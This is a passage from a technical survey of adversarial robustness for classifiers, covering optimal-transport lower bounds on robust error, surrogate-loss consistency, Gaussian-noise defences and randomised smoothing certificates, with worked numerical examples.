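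Such a truncated bound never exceeds 1 − 1/m, because setting every q_v to 1/m satisfies all the remaining constraints. For example, if ten equally likely examples from ten classes can all be perturbed to the same point, the lowest possible robust error is 0.9, but the bound is 0.5 using only pairs and 0.67 using groups of up to three.

Dai and colleagues also compute an upper bound on the least robust error, to judge how much truncation weakens the lower bound. It generalises the Caro–Wei bound from graph theory, which gives a minimum size for the largest set of points with no lines between them. A classifier can be robust on all the examples in such a set. In the triangle, the classical version guarantees only one point, so the upper bound on the error is 2/3. On benchmark datasets, Dai and colleagues report that the upper and truncated lower bounds nearly agree at the perturbation sizes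 used in practice, whereas combining the bounds for all pairs of classes gives a very loose result. They also find that adversarially trained classifiers fall much further short of the optimum with many classes than with two. Overlap between the classes in the data does not explain this shortfall, because the optimum already includes the error that overlap causes.

Entropic regularisation keeps the full transport problem but adds a small term that favours spread-out couplings. The Sinkhorn algorithm can then find the optimum by repeatedly rescaling the coupling to match each of the K distributions in turn. García Trillos and colleagues used it on small samples of CIFAR-10 and MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. They warn that standard algorithms of this kind may need too much computation beyond four classes. A coupling for 200 examples in four classes has 201⁴ entries, or about 1.6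 billion, if stored in full. The smoothing itself doesn't invalidate the bound, because any coupling with the right marginals describes a possible attack.

In 2025, Penka applied another method, genetic column generation, to this problem. Column generation solves the linear programme for a small collection of groups, then adds groups that would improve the solution. The genetic version finds candidates by randomly altering groups already in use. The method suits this problem because some optimal solution uses no more groups than there are examples, so the case above needs at most 200 of its 6.8 million groups. Stopping early still gives a valid lower bound, but the random search is not generally guaranteed to find the optimum quickly.

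### Losses other than the error rate

Robust error uses the 0-1 loss, which counts mistakes, but engineers usually train networks with the cross-entropy loss. If a classifier gives the correct label probability q and draws its answer at random from its predicted probabilities, its expected 0-1 loss is 1 − q. Its cross-entropy loss is −ln q, which is at least 1 − q and grows without limit as q approaches 0.

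García Trillos and García Trillos (2025), in *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness for Multiclass Classification with General Loss Functions*, extend the transport results to any convex loss. They prove that the lowest average loss under attack equals the value of a dual problem with one function per class. For finite data, this dual is a convex problem with finitely many variables. For cross-entropy and the ε-ball attacker, the constraints are the same as those of the conflict hypergraph, but the objective is to maximise the average of ln q_v instead of the average of q_v.

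If two conflicting inputs have probabilities 0.7 and 0.3, the classifier minimises the 0-1 loss by always choosing the more likely label, which gives an average loss of 0.3. The same choice makes the cross-entropy loss infinite. Cross-entropy is lowest, averaging 0.61, when the classifier gives the labels probabilities 0.7 and 0.3.

Because the cross-entropy loss is never below the 0-1 loss, the earlier bounds also apply to it, but they are looser. García Trillos and García Trillos study a family of losses between the two, (1 − q^(1−α))/(1 − α). Setting α = 0 gives the 0-1 loss, and the limit α → 1 gives cross-entropy. The lower bound rises with α, as the triangle shows:

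| Loss | Balls meet only in pairs | All three balls meet |
|---|---|---|
| 0-1 (α = 0) | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| α = 0.75 | 0.64 | 0.96 |
| Cross-entropy | 0.69 | 1.10 |

The larger numbers are limits on training loss under attack, so they do not mean that the attacker forces more mistakes. They are useful for measuring how close a network's loss is to the lowest possible value.

García Trillos and García Trillos computed the bounds for 50 MNIST images of each of the digits 1, 4, 7 and 9, using groups of up to two or three images. Groups of up to three gave higher bounds, but only slightly higher when ε was small. With a limit on the change to each pixel, the solver failed to converge for cross-entropy at large ε. The loss with α = 0.75 is a useful substitute in that case because its bound is still valid for cross-entropy and is tighter than the 0-1 bound.

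## Does an optimal robust classifier exist, and can training reach it?

The lower bounds give a value that the robust error of a classifier can approach. It is a separate question whether any classifier attains that value, and whether training on a smooth loss such as cross-entropy leads to one that does. Both questions assume that robust error is defined for every classifier, which itself needs justification.

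### When the formula has no value

With two classes, a classifier can be described by the set A of points it labels +. Let A⊕ε be the set of inputs from which an attacker can reach A by moving at most ε. The classifier makes a robust error on an input with true label − exactly when that input lies in A⊕ε, so the robust error depends on the probability of A⊕ε. Probabilities are defined only for measurable sets, usually taken to be the Borel sets, which are the open sets and everything that can be built from them by complements and countable unions. However, A⊕ε may not be a Borel set even when A is.

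Pydi and Jog (2022), in *The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk*, construct a Borel set A in three dimensions for which A⊕ε is not Borel. They start from a Borel set S in a flat square of side 2ε whose projection onto the square's middle line is not Borel (such sets are known to exist). They obtain A by lifting S vertically onto the half-cylinder of radius ε that stands over the square and has the middle line as its axis. Each point of the half-cylinder is exactly ε from one point of the axis and further from all the others. A point of the axis therefore lies in A⊕ε exactly when it lies in the projection of S. Since A⊕ε meets the axis in a set that is not Borel, A⊕ε is not Borel either.

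Several repairs exist, and they describe slightly different attackers. Morris and Murray (2024), in *Uniform Convergence of Adversarially Robust Classifiers*, let the attacker move an input by strictly less than ε. The inputs that can reach A then form a union of open balls, which is open and hence Borel. Two inputs with opposite labels exactly 2ε apart no longer conflict. Another repair replaces A⊕ε with the set of all points whose distance from A is at most ε. This set is always closed, but it can include inputs that the attacker cannot move into A. For example, if A is the open interval (0, 1), an input at −ε is at distance ε from A, but moving it by ε only brings it to 0, which is outside A.

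Pydi and Jog keep the attacker unchanged and enlarge the collection of measurable sets. They show that A⊕ε is always the continuous image of a Borel set, and that every probability distribution extends uniquely to such sets, so the robust error of a Borel classifier is always well defined.

All of these versions agree when the two classes have densities, because they differ only on the shell of points at distance exactly ε from A, which has zero volume. Suppose x is a point of the shell and r is a small radius. Moving r/2 from x towards A gives a new point, and the ball of radius r/4 around it lies entirely closer than ε to A, so it misses the shell. Every small ball centred on a point of the shell therefore contains a ball of a quarter its radius that misses the shell, and a set with this property has zero volume.

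This measurability problem never arises for trained networks. A network's score is a continuous function of the input, so the set it labels + is open, the rest is closed, and both corresponding reachable sets are measurable. The repairs matter for theorems about all classifiers. Pydi and Jog write that neglecting these issues has led to incorrect proofs in some theoretical papers.

### Moving points and moving distributions

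So far, the attacker has picked a bad point for each input separately. Other papers let the attacker choose a function that moves every input by at most ε, or replace the whole distribution of a class with a nearby one. They measure nearness by the ∞-Wasserstein distance, the smallest r for which some coupling of the two distributions pairs only points at most r apart. This is much stricter than the average distance W₁. For example, moving a tenth of the inputs by 10ε and leaving the others in place gives an average distance of ε but an ∞-Wasserstein distance of 10ε.

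Pydi and Jog prove that, for a fixed Borel classifier, all three attackers cause the same robust error. If P′ is within ε of P₋, all the probability that P′ puts in A came from points within ε of A, so P′(A) is at most P₋(A⊕ε). To show that some P′ reaches this bound, they use a selection theorem to obtain a single measurable function that sends every point of A⊕ε into A. The equivalence extends to other losses and to several classes under mild conditions on the loss.

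The choice of attacker matters more when the attacker has to move first, because splitting an input's probability between several points can then help, as it did in the triangle. Suppose a − input at 0 has probability 1/2 and two + inputs, at −1.8ε and 1.8ε, have probability 1/4 each. An attacker who has to move each input whole can merge the − input with only one + input, which forces an error of 1/4. An attacker who sends half of the − probability to −0.9ε and half to 0.9ε can merge it with both + inputs and force an error of 1/2, which equals the lowest robust error.

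### Existence and the order of moves

An attacker who moves first can never do better than one who sees the classifier. Pydi and Jog prove that, for two classes in ordinary space, the attacker does equally well in both cases:

least robust error = largest Bayes error between P₋′ and P₊′,

where P₋′ and P₊′ range over the distributions within ε of P₋ and P₊ in the ∞-Wasserstein distance. They also prove that some classifier attains the left-hand side and some pair of distributions attains the right-hand side. Frank and Niles-Weed (2023), in *The Adversarial Consistency of Surrogate Risks for Binary Classification*, extend the result to data without densities and show that the optimal classifier can be a Borel set. For the Gaussian classes with means ±1 and ε = 0.5, both sides equal the 0.309 found earlier.

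Because the equality concerns classifiers that do not randomise, it can fail when there are more than two classes. In the triangle with side 1.8ε, the best deterministic classifier has robust error 2/3, but an attacker who moves first can force an error of only 1/2.

The proof for ordinary space uses an inequality about reachable sets. The inputs that can reach A or B are those in A⊕ε or B⊕ε, and any input that can reach the overlap of A and B lies in both. Hence

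P((A∪B)⊕ε) + P((A∩B)⊕ε) ≤ P(A⊕ε) + P(B⊕ε).

Applying this to both classes shows that the robust errors of A∪B and A∩B add up to no more than those of A and B. So if A and B are both optimal, their union and intersection are too.

Pydi and Jog also prove the equality for more general spaces in which every two points have a midpoint, but there they guarantee only classifiers arbitrarily close to optimal. Without midpoints, the theory can fail. Suppose every two distinct points are exactly 1 apart and ε = 1/2. The attacker cannot move any input, yet under the rule that inputs at most 2ε apart conflict, every pair would conflict.

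Morris and Murray prove that optimal robust classifiers converge to the Bayes classifier as ε shrinks to 0, if the data satisfy regularity conditions and the Bayes classifier is essentially unique. The convergence is in Hausdorff distance, which is small only if every point in each classifier's set of + labels is near the other's set. Earlier results controlled only the volume on which the classifiers disagree, so they did not rule out a small misplaced region of + labels far from the true boundary. For the two Gaussian classes with mean 0 and standard deviations 2 and 1, the optimal boundaries are ±2.35 at ε = 0.5, ±1.53 at ε = 0.1 and ±1.38 at ε = 0.01, compared with ±1.36 for the Bayes classifier.

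### A loss that falls to its minimum while every input is misclassified

Training adjusts a real-valued score f(x), and the classifier outputs + when the score is positive. Almost all small changes to f leave the number of mistakes unchanged, so the gradient of that number doesn't show how to improve f. Engineers therefore minimise a surrogate loss φ(α), where α is f(x) for inputs labelled + and −f(x) for inputs labelled −. Common choices are the hinge loss max(0, 1 − α) and the logistic loss ln(1 + e^(−α)), which is cross-entropy for two classes. The adversarial surrogate risk is the average, over inputs, of the largest loss in each input's perturbation set.

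A surrogate loss is consistent for a distribution if every sequence of functions whose surrogate risk tends to its minimum also has error tending to its minimum. Without an attacker, a convex loss is consistent for every distribution exactly when it has a negative derivative at 0, as the hinge and logistic losses do.

With an attacker, no convex loss is consistent for every distribution. Frank and Niles-Weed give a counterexample adapted from work by Meunier and colleagues. Suppose the two classes are equally likely and both are uniformly distributed over the same ball of radius ε/2. Any two points in the ball are at most ε apart, so the attacker can move any input to any point in the ball. Let f_n equal 1/n at the centre and −1/n everywhere else. The attacker moves negative inputs to the centre and positive inputs away from it, so the classifier misclassifies all of them. Its robust error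 is therefore 1, while a constant classifier's is 1/2.

This barely affects the surrogate risk. Every attacked input has loss φ(−1/n), which tends to φ(0) as n grows. For a convex loss, φ(0) is the lowest possible risk, because the classes are identical and the average of φ(α) and φ(−α) is never below φ(0). The table includes the ramp loss min(1, max(0, 1 − α)), which is not convex.

| n | Hinge risk | Logistic risk | Ramp risk | Robust error |
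|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 1.313 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1.10 | 0.744 | 1 | 1 |
| 100 | 1.01 | 0.698 | 1 | 1 |
| Best possible | 1.00 | 0.693 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The f_n converge to the constant score 0, which minimises the convex surrogate risks and also gives the best robust error. So checking the exact minimiser would not reveal the problem. But training produces a sequence of approximations, and a score very close to 0 can have either sign.

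### Which losses are safe for every distribution

Frank and Niles-Weed prove that a surrogate loss φ is consistent under attack for every distribution if and only if some α makes the average of φ(α) and φ(−α) smaller than φ(0). This means that when the two labels are equally likely, some nonzero score must have a lower expected loss than a score of 0. The ramp loss meets this condition, since its expected loss is 1/2 at a score of 1 and 1 at a score of 0. A nonconvex loss can still fail. The sigmoid loss 1/(1 + e^α) is not convex, but its average is 1/2 for every α, so it fails. Shifting it to 1/(1 + e^(α−1)) raises the loss at a score of 0 to 0.73 but keeps the expected loss at very large scores close to 1/2, so the shifted version passes.

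Their proof uses an optimal attack, which also exists for surrogate losses. If the surrogate risk of f is close to the minimum, f must do nearly as well as possible on the attacked data, and the optimal attack must be nearly the worst one for f. The second property carries over from the surrogate loss to the number of mistakes unless many scores are close to 0, where a negligible change in loss can flip a label. Under the condition on φ, scores near 0 have a surrogate loss a fixed amount above the optimum, so f can have only a few of them.

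For the ramp loss, a function's excess robust error (the amount above the minimum) is at most its excess adversarial ramp risk. A function within 0.02 of the lowest adversarial ramp risk is therefore within 0.02 of the lowest robust error. But the ramp loss is flat for all misclassified inputs, so its gradient doesn't help correct them. This is one reason to use a convex surrogate.

### When convex losses work

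The counterexample is extreme, since no classifier can do better than guessing. Frank's *Adversarial Consistency and the Uniqueness of the Adversarial Bayes Classifier* (2024) proves that, for data with a density, the usual convex losses are consistent for a distribution exactly when all its optimal robust classifiers are equivalent up to degeneracy. Two optimal robust classifiers are equivalent in this sense if every set between their intersection and their union is also optimal, which means they differ only where the choice of label doesn't affect the robust error.

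In the counterexample, "always +" and "always −" are both optimal, with robust error 1/2. A classifier that labels half of the ball + and the other half − lies between them but has robust error 1, so the two optimal classifiers are not equivalent and consistency fails.

Equivalently, the optimal classifier is unique up to degeneracy if and only if, under some optimal attack, the attacked data have probability zero of being at a tie, meaning a point where the two labels are equally likely. For the Gaussian classes with means ±1 and ε = 0.5, the only tie is at 0, so hinge and logistic training are consistent. Once ε reaches 1, the optimal attack makes the classes coincide, so every point is a tie.

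This can happen even when the label of almost every original input is certain. Suppose − inputs are uniform on [−0.1, 0], + inputs are uniform on [0, 0.1] and ε = 0.2. The attacker can then move any input to any point in the other class's interval. Both constant classifiers are again optimal, and the threshold at 0, which has zero error without an attacker, has robust error 1.

The failure can occur even when most of the data can be classified robustly. If 10% of the data lie in a small ball like the one in the counterexample and the classes in the remaining 90% are far apart, the lowest robust error is 0.05. Scores slightly above and below 0 in the ball can double this error to 0.10 while barely changing a convex loss.

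### How fast the robust error follows the loss

Consistency concerns only the limit, so it doesn't bound the robust error at a particular value of the loss. *Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds for Binary Classification* (Frank, 2025) gives such bounds for two classes, and they depend on how close the classes come to being equally likely in the attacked data.

The easiest case is data whose classes lie more than 2ε apart, so zero robust error is possible. Any input on which the attacker succeeds has a loss of at least φ(0), so the robust error is at most the adversarial surrogate risk divided by φ(0). For the logistic loss, φ(0) is 0.693, so a risk of 0.05 guarantees a robust error below 0.073.

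Next, suppose that under an optimal attack the probability of the label + differs from 1/2 by at least a at every point. Frank's bound on the excess robust error is then

2.618 / (φ(0) − C(½ − a)) × the excess surrogate risk,

where 2.618 is (3 + √5)/2 and C(p) is the lowest average loss at a point where the label + has probability p. In one of her examples, inputs lie in two intervals, with + having probability 1/4 in the left interval and 3/4 in the right one. The gap between the intervals is at least 2ε, and an optimal attack leaves every input where it is, so a = 1/4. The factor is then about 5.2 for the hinge loss and 20 for the logistic loss. As a approaches 0, the factor for the hinge loss grows like 1.3/a. Losses that satisfy Frank and Niles-Weed's condition have a finite factor even at a = 0, which gives a bound for every distribution.

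Gaussian classes fall between these cases because exact ties have probability zero but near-ties have positive probability. Frank's third bound covers this situation and holds whenever the optimal classifier is unique up to degeneracy. For the hinge loss and Gaussian classes, the bound shrinks roughly like the square root of the excess risk, up to a logarithmic factor, but its constants are poor. For two Gaussian classes with standard deviation 1, means 1.2 apart and ε = 0.1, using Frank's estimate of the number of near-ties, the hinge risk must come within about 0.0003 of its minimum before the bound on the excess robust error falls below 1. Frank attributes part of the constant to the method of proof, and it is an open question whether the bounds can be improved.

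These results help to locate the cause when an adversarially trained network does badly. If the classes are more than 2ε apart, some function has adversarial logistic risk as close to 0 as we like. A two-class network with a robust error of 34% on the population has a risk of at least 0.34 × ln 2, or about 0.24. This is far from the minimum, so the convex surrogate cannot explain the error. The cause may be too little data, too restricted a network, or a failure of the optimiser.

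The theorems above all minimise over every measurable function, and some of the difficulty returns when the form of the classifier is restricted. *Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory* (Zhong, 2025) studies bounds for restricted classes such as linear functions and networks with one hidden layer. Under mild assumptions, no useful bound holds for convex losses or the sigmoid loss when each input contributes its largest loss under attack, but bounds do hold for the ramp loss. Zhong also designs smooth losses for several classes and reports that networks trained with them had higher accuracy, both with and without an attack, than networks trained with TRADES, a widely used robust training method. That comparison used particular attacks, so it doesn't guarantee the same result against others.

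### Transport in the training objective

In 2018, Yao Li and colleagues put optimal transport directly into the training loss with their Optimal Transport Classifier, or OT-Classifier. One network compresses each image into a short vector and another classifies the vector. The training loss is the sum of the classification loss and a penalty on the discrepancy between the distribution of the vectors and a fixed distribution, such as a Gaussian. They reasoned that images vary in far fewer ways than they have pixels, and that networks with fewer input dimensions are less vulnerable. They reported better results than earlier defences on several image collections.

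Bouniot, Audigier and Loesch proposed Sinkhorn adversarial training in 2021. Their method is adversarial training with an added penalty on the transport cost between the network's internal representations of clean and attacked images. The Sinkhorn algorithm approximates this cost. They tested the method on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes. They measured accuracy over a range of perturbation sizes, rather than at a single ε, and compared the areas under the resulting curves. By that measure, their method did better overall than the defences they compared it with.

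Both methods use transport to compare representations inside a network, whereas the theorems on unavoidable error use it to compare the classes themselves and apply to every classifier. The methods' experimental results are also weaker evidence than a theorem, because tests with particular attacks can miss one that would succeed. Such tests can therefore underestimate a network's robust error but never overestimate it. In 2020, Tramèr and colleagues showed how large the gap can be by breaking thirteen published defences with adaptive attacks, which are designed for the specific defence. The thirteen did not include the OT-Classifier or Sinkhorn adversarial training, so that work neither confirms nor refutes the accuracies reported for them.

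## Does adding random noise to a classifier guarantee robustness?

Adding random noise to the input gives a guarantee against every attack up to a given size, for any network, which testing with particular attacks cannot do. The noise makes an input and its perturbed version harder to tell apart, so the network's answers have nearly the same distribution on both. More noise extends the guarantee to larger attacks, but too much hides the information needed to classify the input.

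### Nearby inputs, nearby answers

Pinot, Meunier and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretical evidence for adversarial robustness through randomization*, describe a noisy classifier as a map from each input x to a distribution M(x) over labels. The classifier is robust if M(x) and M(z) are close whenever z is within ε of x. This definition is a version of prediction change, so it doesn't require correct answers. A classifier that ignores its input and picks a label at random is perfectly robust in this sense.

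One measure of closeness is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. Suppose M(x) gives "cat" probability 0.9 and "dog" 0.1, while M(z) gives them 0.8 and 0.2. The distance is then 0.1. If it is at most κ for every z within ε of x, an attack raises the probability of a wrong answer by at most κ. Pinot, Meunier and colleagues (2021), in *On the robustness of randomized classifiers to adversarial examples*, conclude that

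robust error ≤ ordinary error + κ.

The ordinary error here includes any mistakes that the noise itself causes.

The 2019 paper works mainly with the Rényi divergence, which is easier to calculate for many kinds of noise. For distributions P and Q with densities p and q, and an order β > 1, it is

D_β(P, Q) = 1/(β − 1) × ln( average over z from Q of (p(z)/q(z))^β ).

In the example, with P = M(x), Q = M(z) and β = 2, the average is 0.9²/0.8 + 0.1²/0.2 = 1.0625, and its logarithm is 0.061. The divergence never falls as β rises. It tends to the Kullback–Leibler divergence (0.037 here) as β approaches 1, and to the logarithm of the largest ratio p/q (0.118 here) as β grows without limit. A small Rényi divergence implies a small total variation distance, so the bound above can use either measure.

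### Why the rest of the network doesn't matter

The distribution M(x) depends on millions of network weights, but we can bound how far apart M(x) and M(z) are without using the weights. By the data processing inequality, processing the noisy inputs cannot increase either measure, so a bound for the noisy inputs also holds for M(x) and M(z).

For total variation, this holds because the network outputs "cat" exactly when the noisy input falls in a certain region, and no region's probability changes by more than the total variation distance between the noisy inputs. For the Rényi divergence, when the network gives several noisy inputs the same label, their ratios p/q are replaced by a weighted average. Since x^β is convex, this cannot increase the average in the definition.

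The same reasoning applies to noise added at an inner layer. The guarantee then depends on how far an attack can move the activations at that layer, which Pinot and colleagues call the sensitivity of the layers before it.

The main theorem covers noise from exponential families, with densities of the form exp(⟨t(z), θ⟩ − u(θ) + k(z)). This class includes the Gaussian and many other common distributions. If a bounded shift in z changes t and k by a bounded amount, it also changes the log-density by a bounded amount, which bounds the Rényi divergence. For Laplace noise, with density proportional to e^(−|z|/b) in each coordinate, a shift changes the log-density by at most the sum of the absolute coordinate shifts divided by b, so every Rényi divergence is at most that number. Gaussian noise needs a separate calculation because the ratio of two shifted Gaussian densities has no upper bound.

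Pinot and colleagues then bound the damage from an attack. If the Rényi divergence is at most κ, then

robust error − ordinary error ≤ 1 − e^(−κ) × average of e^(−H(M(x))),

where H is the Shannon entropy, a measure of how uncertain the answer is. The proof bounds the extra error by the probability that two independent answers, one at x and one at z, differ. This is wasteful when the classifier is uncertain, since two draws from the same distribution can differ too. If every M(x) gives probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, the right-hand side is 0.28 even for κ = 0, when an attack has no effect at all.

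### Gaussian noise in numbers

Let the noise be Gaussian with standard deviation σ in every coordinate, and let s be the Euclidean length of the perturbation divided by σ. Write Φ(t) for the probability that a standard normal variable is below t. The distributions of the two noisy inputs then have

- Rényi divergence βs²/2,
- total variation distance 2Φ(s/2) − 1.

(One theorem in the 2021 paper prints σ where its proof gives σ² in the Rényi bound.)

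For a shift of 0.25 standard deviations, the total variation distance is about 0.10, so the probability of a wrong answer rises by at most about 0.10 for any network. The entropy bound is smaller only when the network is almost certain of its answers, which with two labels means giving one of them a probability of about 98.6% or more.

Image attacks are often much larger relative to the noise. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, scaled here to between 0 and 1. If the attacker changes each one by 8/255, the perturbation has Euclidean length 8/255 × √3,072 ≈ 1.74. With σ = 0.25, this is almost seven standard deviations. The total variation distance is then about 0.9995, so the guarantee rules out almost nothing. Reducing the distance back to 0.10 would require noise with a standard deviation of about 7, or seven times the full range of the pixel values.

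The 2019 experiments by Pinot and colleagues show a similar gap between measured and guaranteed robustness. They trained networks on CIFAR-10 with pixel values scaled to between −1 and 1. Gaussian noise with standard deviation 0.5 reduced accuracy without an attacker from 95.8% to 82.4%. Under a 20-step attack that changed each value by up to 0.06, roughly the same relative size as 8/255 above, the noisy network was 58.7% accurate, compared with 45.6% for an adversarially trained network. However, the theorems guarantee nothing for an attack of this size, because the total variation bound is 0.999. The attack averaged over 80 draws of the noise at each step, and Pinot and colleagues acknowledge that averaging over many more would weaken the results.

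For a smaller perturbation, of Euclidean length 0.5 on the same scale (one standard deviation), the bound is 0.38, which guarantees an accuracy of about 44%. The 2021 paper reports 45%, and also bounds the gap between error on the training sample and error on the population. The main term of this second bound grows with √(NK/m), where K is the number of labels, m is the number of training images and N is the number of ε-balls needed to cover them. If the images are so far apart that each ball covers only one, then N = m and the bound is useless.

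### Randomised smoothing

A noisy classifier samples the noise once and outputs the resulting label. Randomised smoothing outputs the label that the network is most likely to give under the noise. If the label probabilities are computed exactly, the smoothed classifier is deterministic. If the correct label has probability 0.6 at some point, a single draw is wrong 40% of the time there, while the smoothed classifier is always right. If there are only two labels and the correct one has probability 0.45, the smoothed classifier is always wrong.

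Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, found the exact radius that Gaussian noise guarantees. Let p_A be the probability of the most likely label at x and p_B that of the runner-up. The smoothed answer stays the same for every perturbation of Euclidean length below

(σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

With two labels, this radius is σΦ⁻¹(p_A). The proof uses only the fact that the region where the network answers A has probability p_A under noise centred at x. The worst case for the defender is the region with this property that has the lowest probability under noise centred at z. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma from hypothesis testing, that region consists of the points where the noise density centred at z is lowest relative to the density centred at x. For Gaussian noise, these points form a half-space with its boundary perpendicular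 to the perturbation. Moving the centre by s standard deviations lowers the half-space's probability from p_A to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − s), which stays above 1/2 as long as s < Φ⁻¹(p_A).

A real network could have this half-space as its region, so the probabilities alone cannot guarantee a larger radius. Earlier guarantees, including one based on the Rényi divergence, gave smaller radii. *Position* (2025), a paper on the limits of certified robustness as a security measure, also rates the worst-case calculation above the alternatives.

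The total variation distance also gives a certificate. Pinot and colleagues show that the most likely label cannot change if its probability exceeds the runner-up's by more than 2κ. The table compares the two methods for two labels. For σ = 0.25, the last column converts the larger radius into a change the attacker may make to all 3,072 values at once.

| Probability of the top label | Radius from total variation | Radius of Cohen and colleagues | Change to every value |
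|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.25σ | 0.25σ | 0.3/255 |
| 0.9 | 1.05σ | 1.28σ | 1.5/255 |
| 0.99 | 1.32σ | 2.33σ | 2.7/255 |
| 0.999 | 1.35σ | 3.09σ | 3.6/255 |

The half-space argument also improves the guarantee for a single noisy answer. Averaging over inputs shows that the robust error is at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(R) + s), where R is the ordinary error. For the CIFAR-10 network with 82.4% accuracy and an attack of one standard deviation (s = 1), this raises the guaranteed accuracy from 44% to 47%.

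Smoothing made it possible to certify large networks because it needs only their predictions. On ImageNet, a collection of full-size photographs with 1,000 classes, Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of test images as correctly classified under any perturbation of Euclidean length up to 0.5. Accuracy without an attacker was 67%. For perturbations of length up to 3, the certified share fell to 12% and accuracy without an attacker fell to 44%. For scale, a perturbation of length 1 can change 1,000 pixel values by 8/255 each.

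Nobody can compute p_A exactly for a neural network, so the procedure estimates it from noisy copies and uses a lower confidence bound. This limits the radius even when every copy receives the same label. With 100,000 copies, the bound at 99.9% confidence gives a radius of 3.81σ, or 0.95 for σ = 0.25. Certifying the length of 1.74 from the earlier example at that noise level would take about four trillion copies, all with the same label. With σ = 1, a p_A of 96% would be enough, but the standard deviation of the noise would equal the full range of pixel values. *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* (2024) identifies the time needed for prediction and certification as the method's main weakness.

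### High dimension

The formula for the certified radius does not contain the number of coordinates n when perturbations are measured by Euclidean length, but it does when the attacker can change every coordinate by up to c. Such a perturbation can have Euclidean length c√n, so the certified c is the Euclidean radius divided by √n.

*Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* (Kumar, Levine and colleagues, 2020) proves that no choice of independent, identically distributed noise can avoid the factor 1/√n. Suppose a network's output depends only on the sum of the coordinates. As in the linear explanation by Goodfellow and colleagues, random changes mostly cancel, so the noise typically moves the sum by only about σ√n, whereas adding c to every coordinate moves it by cn. A value of c around σ/√n is therefore enough to change the answer, whichever noise distribution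 is used. With two labels and a top probability of 0.99, the certified c is at most 7.1σ/√n for any such noise, and Gaussian noise already achieves 2.3σ/√n. More generally, when the attack is limited in ℓp norm (the p-th root of the sum of the p-th powers of the absolute changes) and p > 2, the largest certifiable radius shrinks like n^(−(1/2 − 1/p)).

Uniform noise gives a much weaker guarantee. If the noise in each coordinate is uniform between −b and b, the noisy versions of an input fill a cube of side 2b. Adding c to every coordinate of the input shifts this cube, and the two cubes overlap in only a fraction (1 − c/2b)^n of their volume. Kumar and colleagues deduce that c must be below 2b/n for the guarantee to hold. For a standard deviation of 0.25 and 3,072 coordinates, this limit is about a fourteenth of one 8-bit step.

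Cohen and colleagues argue that higher resolution partly compensates, because larger images remain recognisable under more noise. If each side of an image has four times as many pixels, averaging blocks of 16 pixels cuts the noise to a quarter, so σ can be four times as large. The Euclidean radius and √n then both quadruple, so the certified change per pixel stays the same. This is not enough for uniform noise, where σ would have to grow in proportion to n.

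*Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2024) quotes a bound by Wu and colleagues in which even the Euclidean radius has a factor of 1/√n. For Gaussian noise, the bound still allows a radius that does not depend on n. It equals 5/√n times the radius of a ball that contains the noise with probability slightly above p_A. In high dimension that ball has radius about σ√n, so the bound is about 5σ. The Euclidean radius shrinks only if σ has to shrink as n grows.

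All these limits assume that the certificate uses only the label probabilities under one noise distribution. The review *Rethinking Randomized Smoothing from the Perspective of Scalability* (2023) suggests that double sampling, which also uses the network's predictions under a second distribution, might avoid them.

### Certificates for scores and mixed inputs

The Neyman–Pearson argument works for the average of any bounded function, as *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) notes, so it can certify confidence scores as well as labels. *Robust Conformal Prediction with a Single Binary Certificate* (2025) applies smoothing certificates to conformal prediction, which outputs a set of labels that contains the true one with a chosen probability.

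*Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (Delattre, Wu and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to attackers who change a text and an image together. Separate certificates for the text and the image are not enough. Suppose a safety filter flags an input as unsafe with probability 0.9 under noise, the certificate requires this probability to stay above 0.5, and the text noise masks a certain word with probability 0.65.

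- If the attacker replaces only the word, the probability can fall to 0.55.
- If the attacker shifts only the image, by 1.2 standard deviations, it can fall to 0.53.
- If the attacker does both, it can fall to 0.28.

An attack that changes both text and image can succeed even when the separate certificates for each are valid. The theorem by Delattre and colleagues gives the exact worst case by ranking all noisy text–image pairs by a single likelihood ratio. The combined case matters for safety filters because a harmless text and a harmless image can be unsafe together.

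### Removing the randomness

In practice, a smoothed classifier draws fresh noise for every query, so it can give the same image different labels. *Distributional Adversarial Loss* (Ahmadi, Bhandari et al., 2024) makes any randomised classifier deterministic by drawing t random seeds once, reusing them for every query, and outputting the majority answer over them. For certified radii, it uses the median.

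Their theorem requires a finite perturbation set, with at most A points. With t = (100/η²) × ln(A/δ) seeds, the majority classifier has, with probability at least 1 − δ, robust error at most

δ + the share of examples on which the randomised classifier's worst error probability is at least ½ − η.

The number of seeds grows only with the logarithm of A, but A can be very large. If each of 3,072 values can change by up to 8 steps in either direction, A is 17^3,072. For η = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, the formula gives about 87 million seeds. The constant 100 is larger than necessary, and a direct calculation with Hoeffding's inequality reduces the number to about 440,000.

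Ahmadi and colleagues used far fewer in their experiment. They trained 11 networks on CIFAR-10, each with its own fixed random filters, and took a majority vote. Accuracy under a standard 20-step attack was 63.0%, against 62.5% for an earlier method that votes over 30 fresh draws of the filters. This is weak evidence for derandomisation itself, because the theorem does not cover separately trained networks. The reported accuracy was also higher under AutoAttack, a suite of attacks designed to be strong, than under a one-step attack, which suggests that AutoAttack did not work well against these classifiers.

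A majority vote can lower the robust error or raise it. If the worst error probability is 0.3 on every example, the vote brings the robust error close to zero. But if the randomised classifier has a robust error of 0.1 and nothing more is known, the theorem with η = 0.1 guarantees only that the vote's robust error is at most about 0.25. In the triangle with side 1.8ε, a majority vote raises the best randomised classifier's robust error from 1/2 to at least 2/3, because the vote is deterministic.

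## Can a random choice among classifiers beat every single classifier?

Besides adding noise to the input, a defender can randomise by training several classifiers and drawing one for each query with fixed probabilities. This is called a mixture, or randomised ensemble. Mixing might help because two classifiers may fail under different perturbations, and an attacker who must commit to one perturbation can then fool only one of them.

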